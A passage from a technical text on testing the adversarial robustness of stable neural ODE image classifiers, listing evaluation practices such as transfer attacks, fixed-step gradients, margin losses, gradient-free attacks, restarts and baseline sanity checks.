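The mechanisms above suggest tests for stable neural ODEs. Most of these tests also appear in the guidance by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against treating any checklist as sufficient. Different attacks often succeed on different images, so an image should count as safe only if the classifier withstands every attack tried on it.

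- Transfer attacks from the static model. The static model may have nearly the same decision boundary without the vanishing gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar as possible to the defended network, and images that it misclassifies with high confidence. If the designers trained the extractor and the ODE together, the tester can fit an ordinary final layer to the extractor's features.

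- Transfer attacks from a copy with a shorter T. In the two-attractor example, the gradient at 0.5 is 0.65 at T = 1, and the boundary is the same. Carlini and colleagues say that if a larger constant is supposed to strengthen a defence, testers should show that attacks succeed when it is smaller. Croce and colleagues used this approach on a defence that adjusts each image in 20 steps. For one model, images made on the static version left 65.9% accuracy, and images made on a five-step copy of the defence left 61.1%.

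- Compute gradients through a fixed-step solver. The copy should keep the original weights, save its forward trajectory and agree with the original on clean images. The tester then runs the attacked images through the original network. Carlini and colleagues recommend BPDA, which is based on the same idea. Using 64-bit arithmetic would also reduce rounding.

- Use margin losses as well as cross-entropy. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) concludes that a failed attack says nothing about robustness when the loss is close to zero. Testers should try both the plain margin and AutoAttack's scaled version. The scaled version divides the correct class's lead over a target class by its lead over the average of two other high-scoring classes. SODEF's final layer can make all the wrong classes tie, and the ratio is then 1 however low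 the correct score falls, so this loss gives the attack no reason to lower it.

- Run gradient-free attacks, including one that uses only labels. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack based on scores and one based on labels. The second matters here because strong attraction can make the scores identical for many images. They note that black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image, while the Square Attack in AutoAttack uses 5,000.

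- Use many steps and restarts. Carlini and colleagues advise increasing the number of steps until doubling it no longer helps, and say that at least ten random starting points work well. Restarts are especially useful against attracting dynamics because one of them may land close enough to a boundary for the gradient to be informative. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six automatic checks for attacks whose search has gone wrong, each with a suggested fix.

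- Attack a normally trained baseline with the same code. On CIFAR-10 at l-infinity 8/255, its accuracy should fall to about 0%. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak to measure the stable network either. Carlini and colleagues also advise raising the limit until the attack always succeeds. At an l-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
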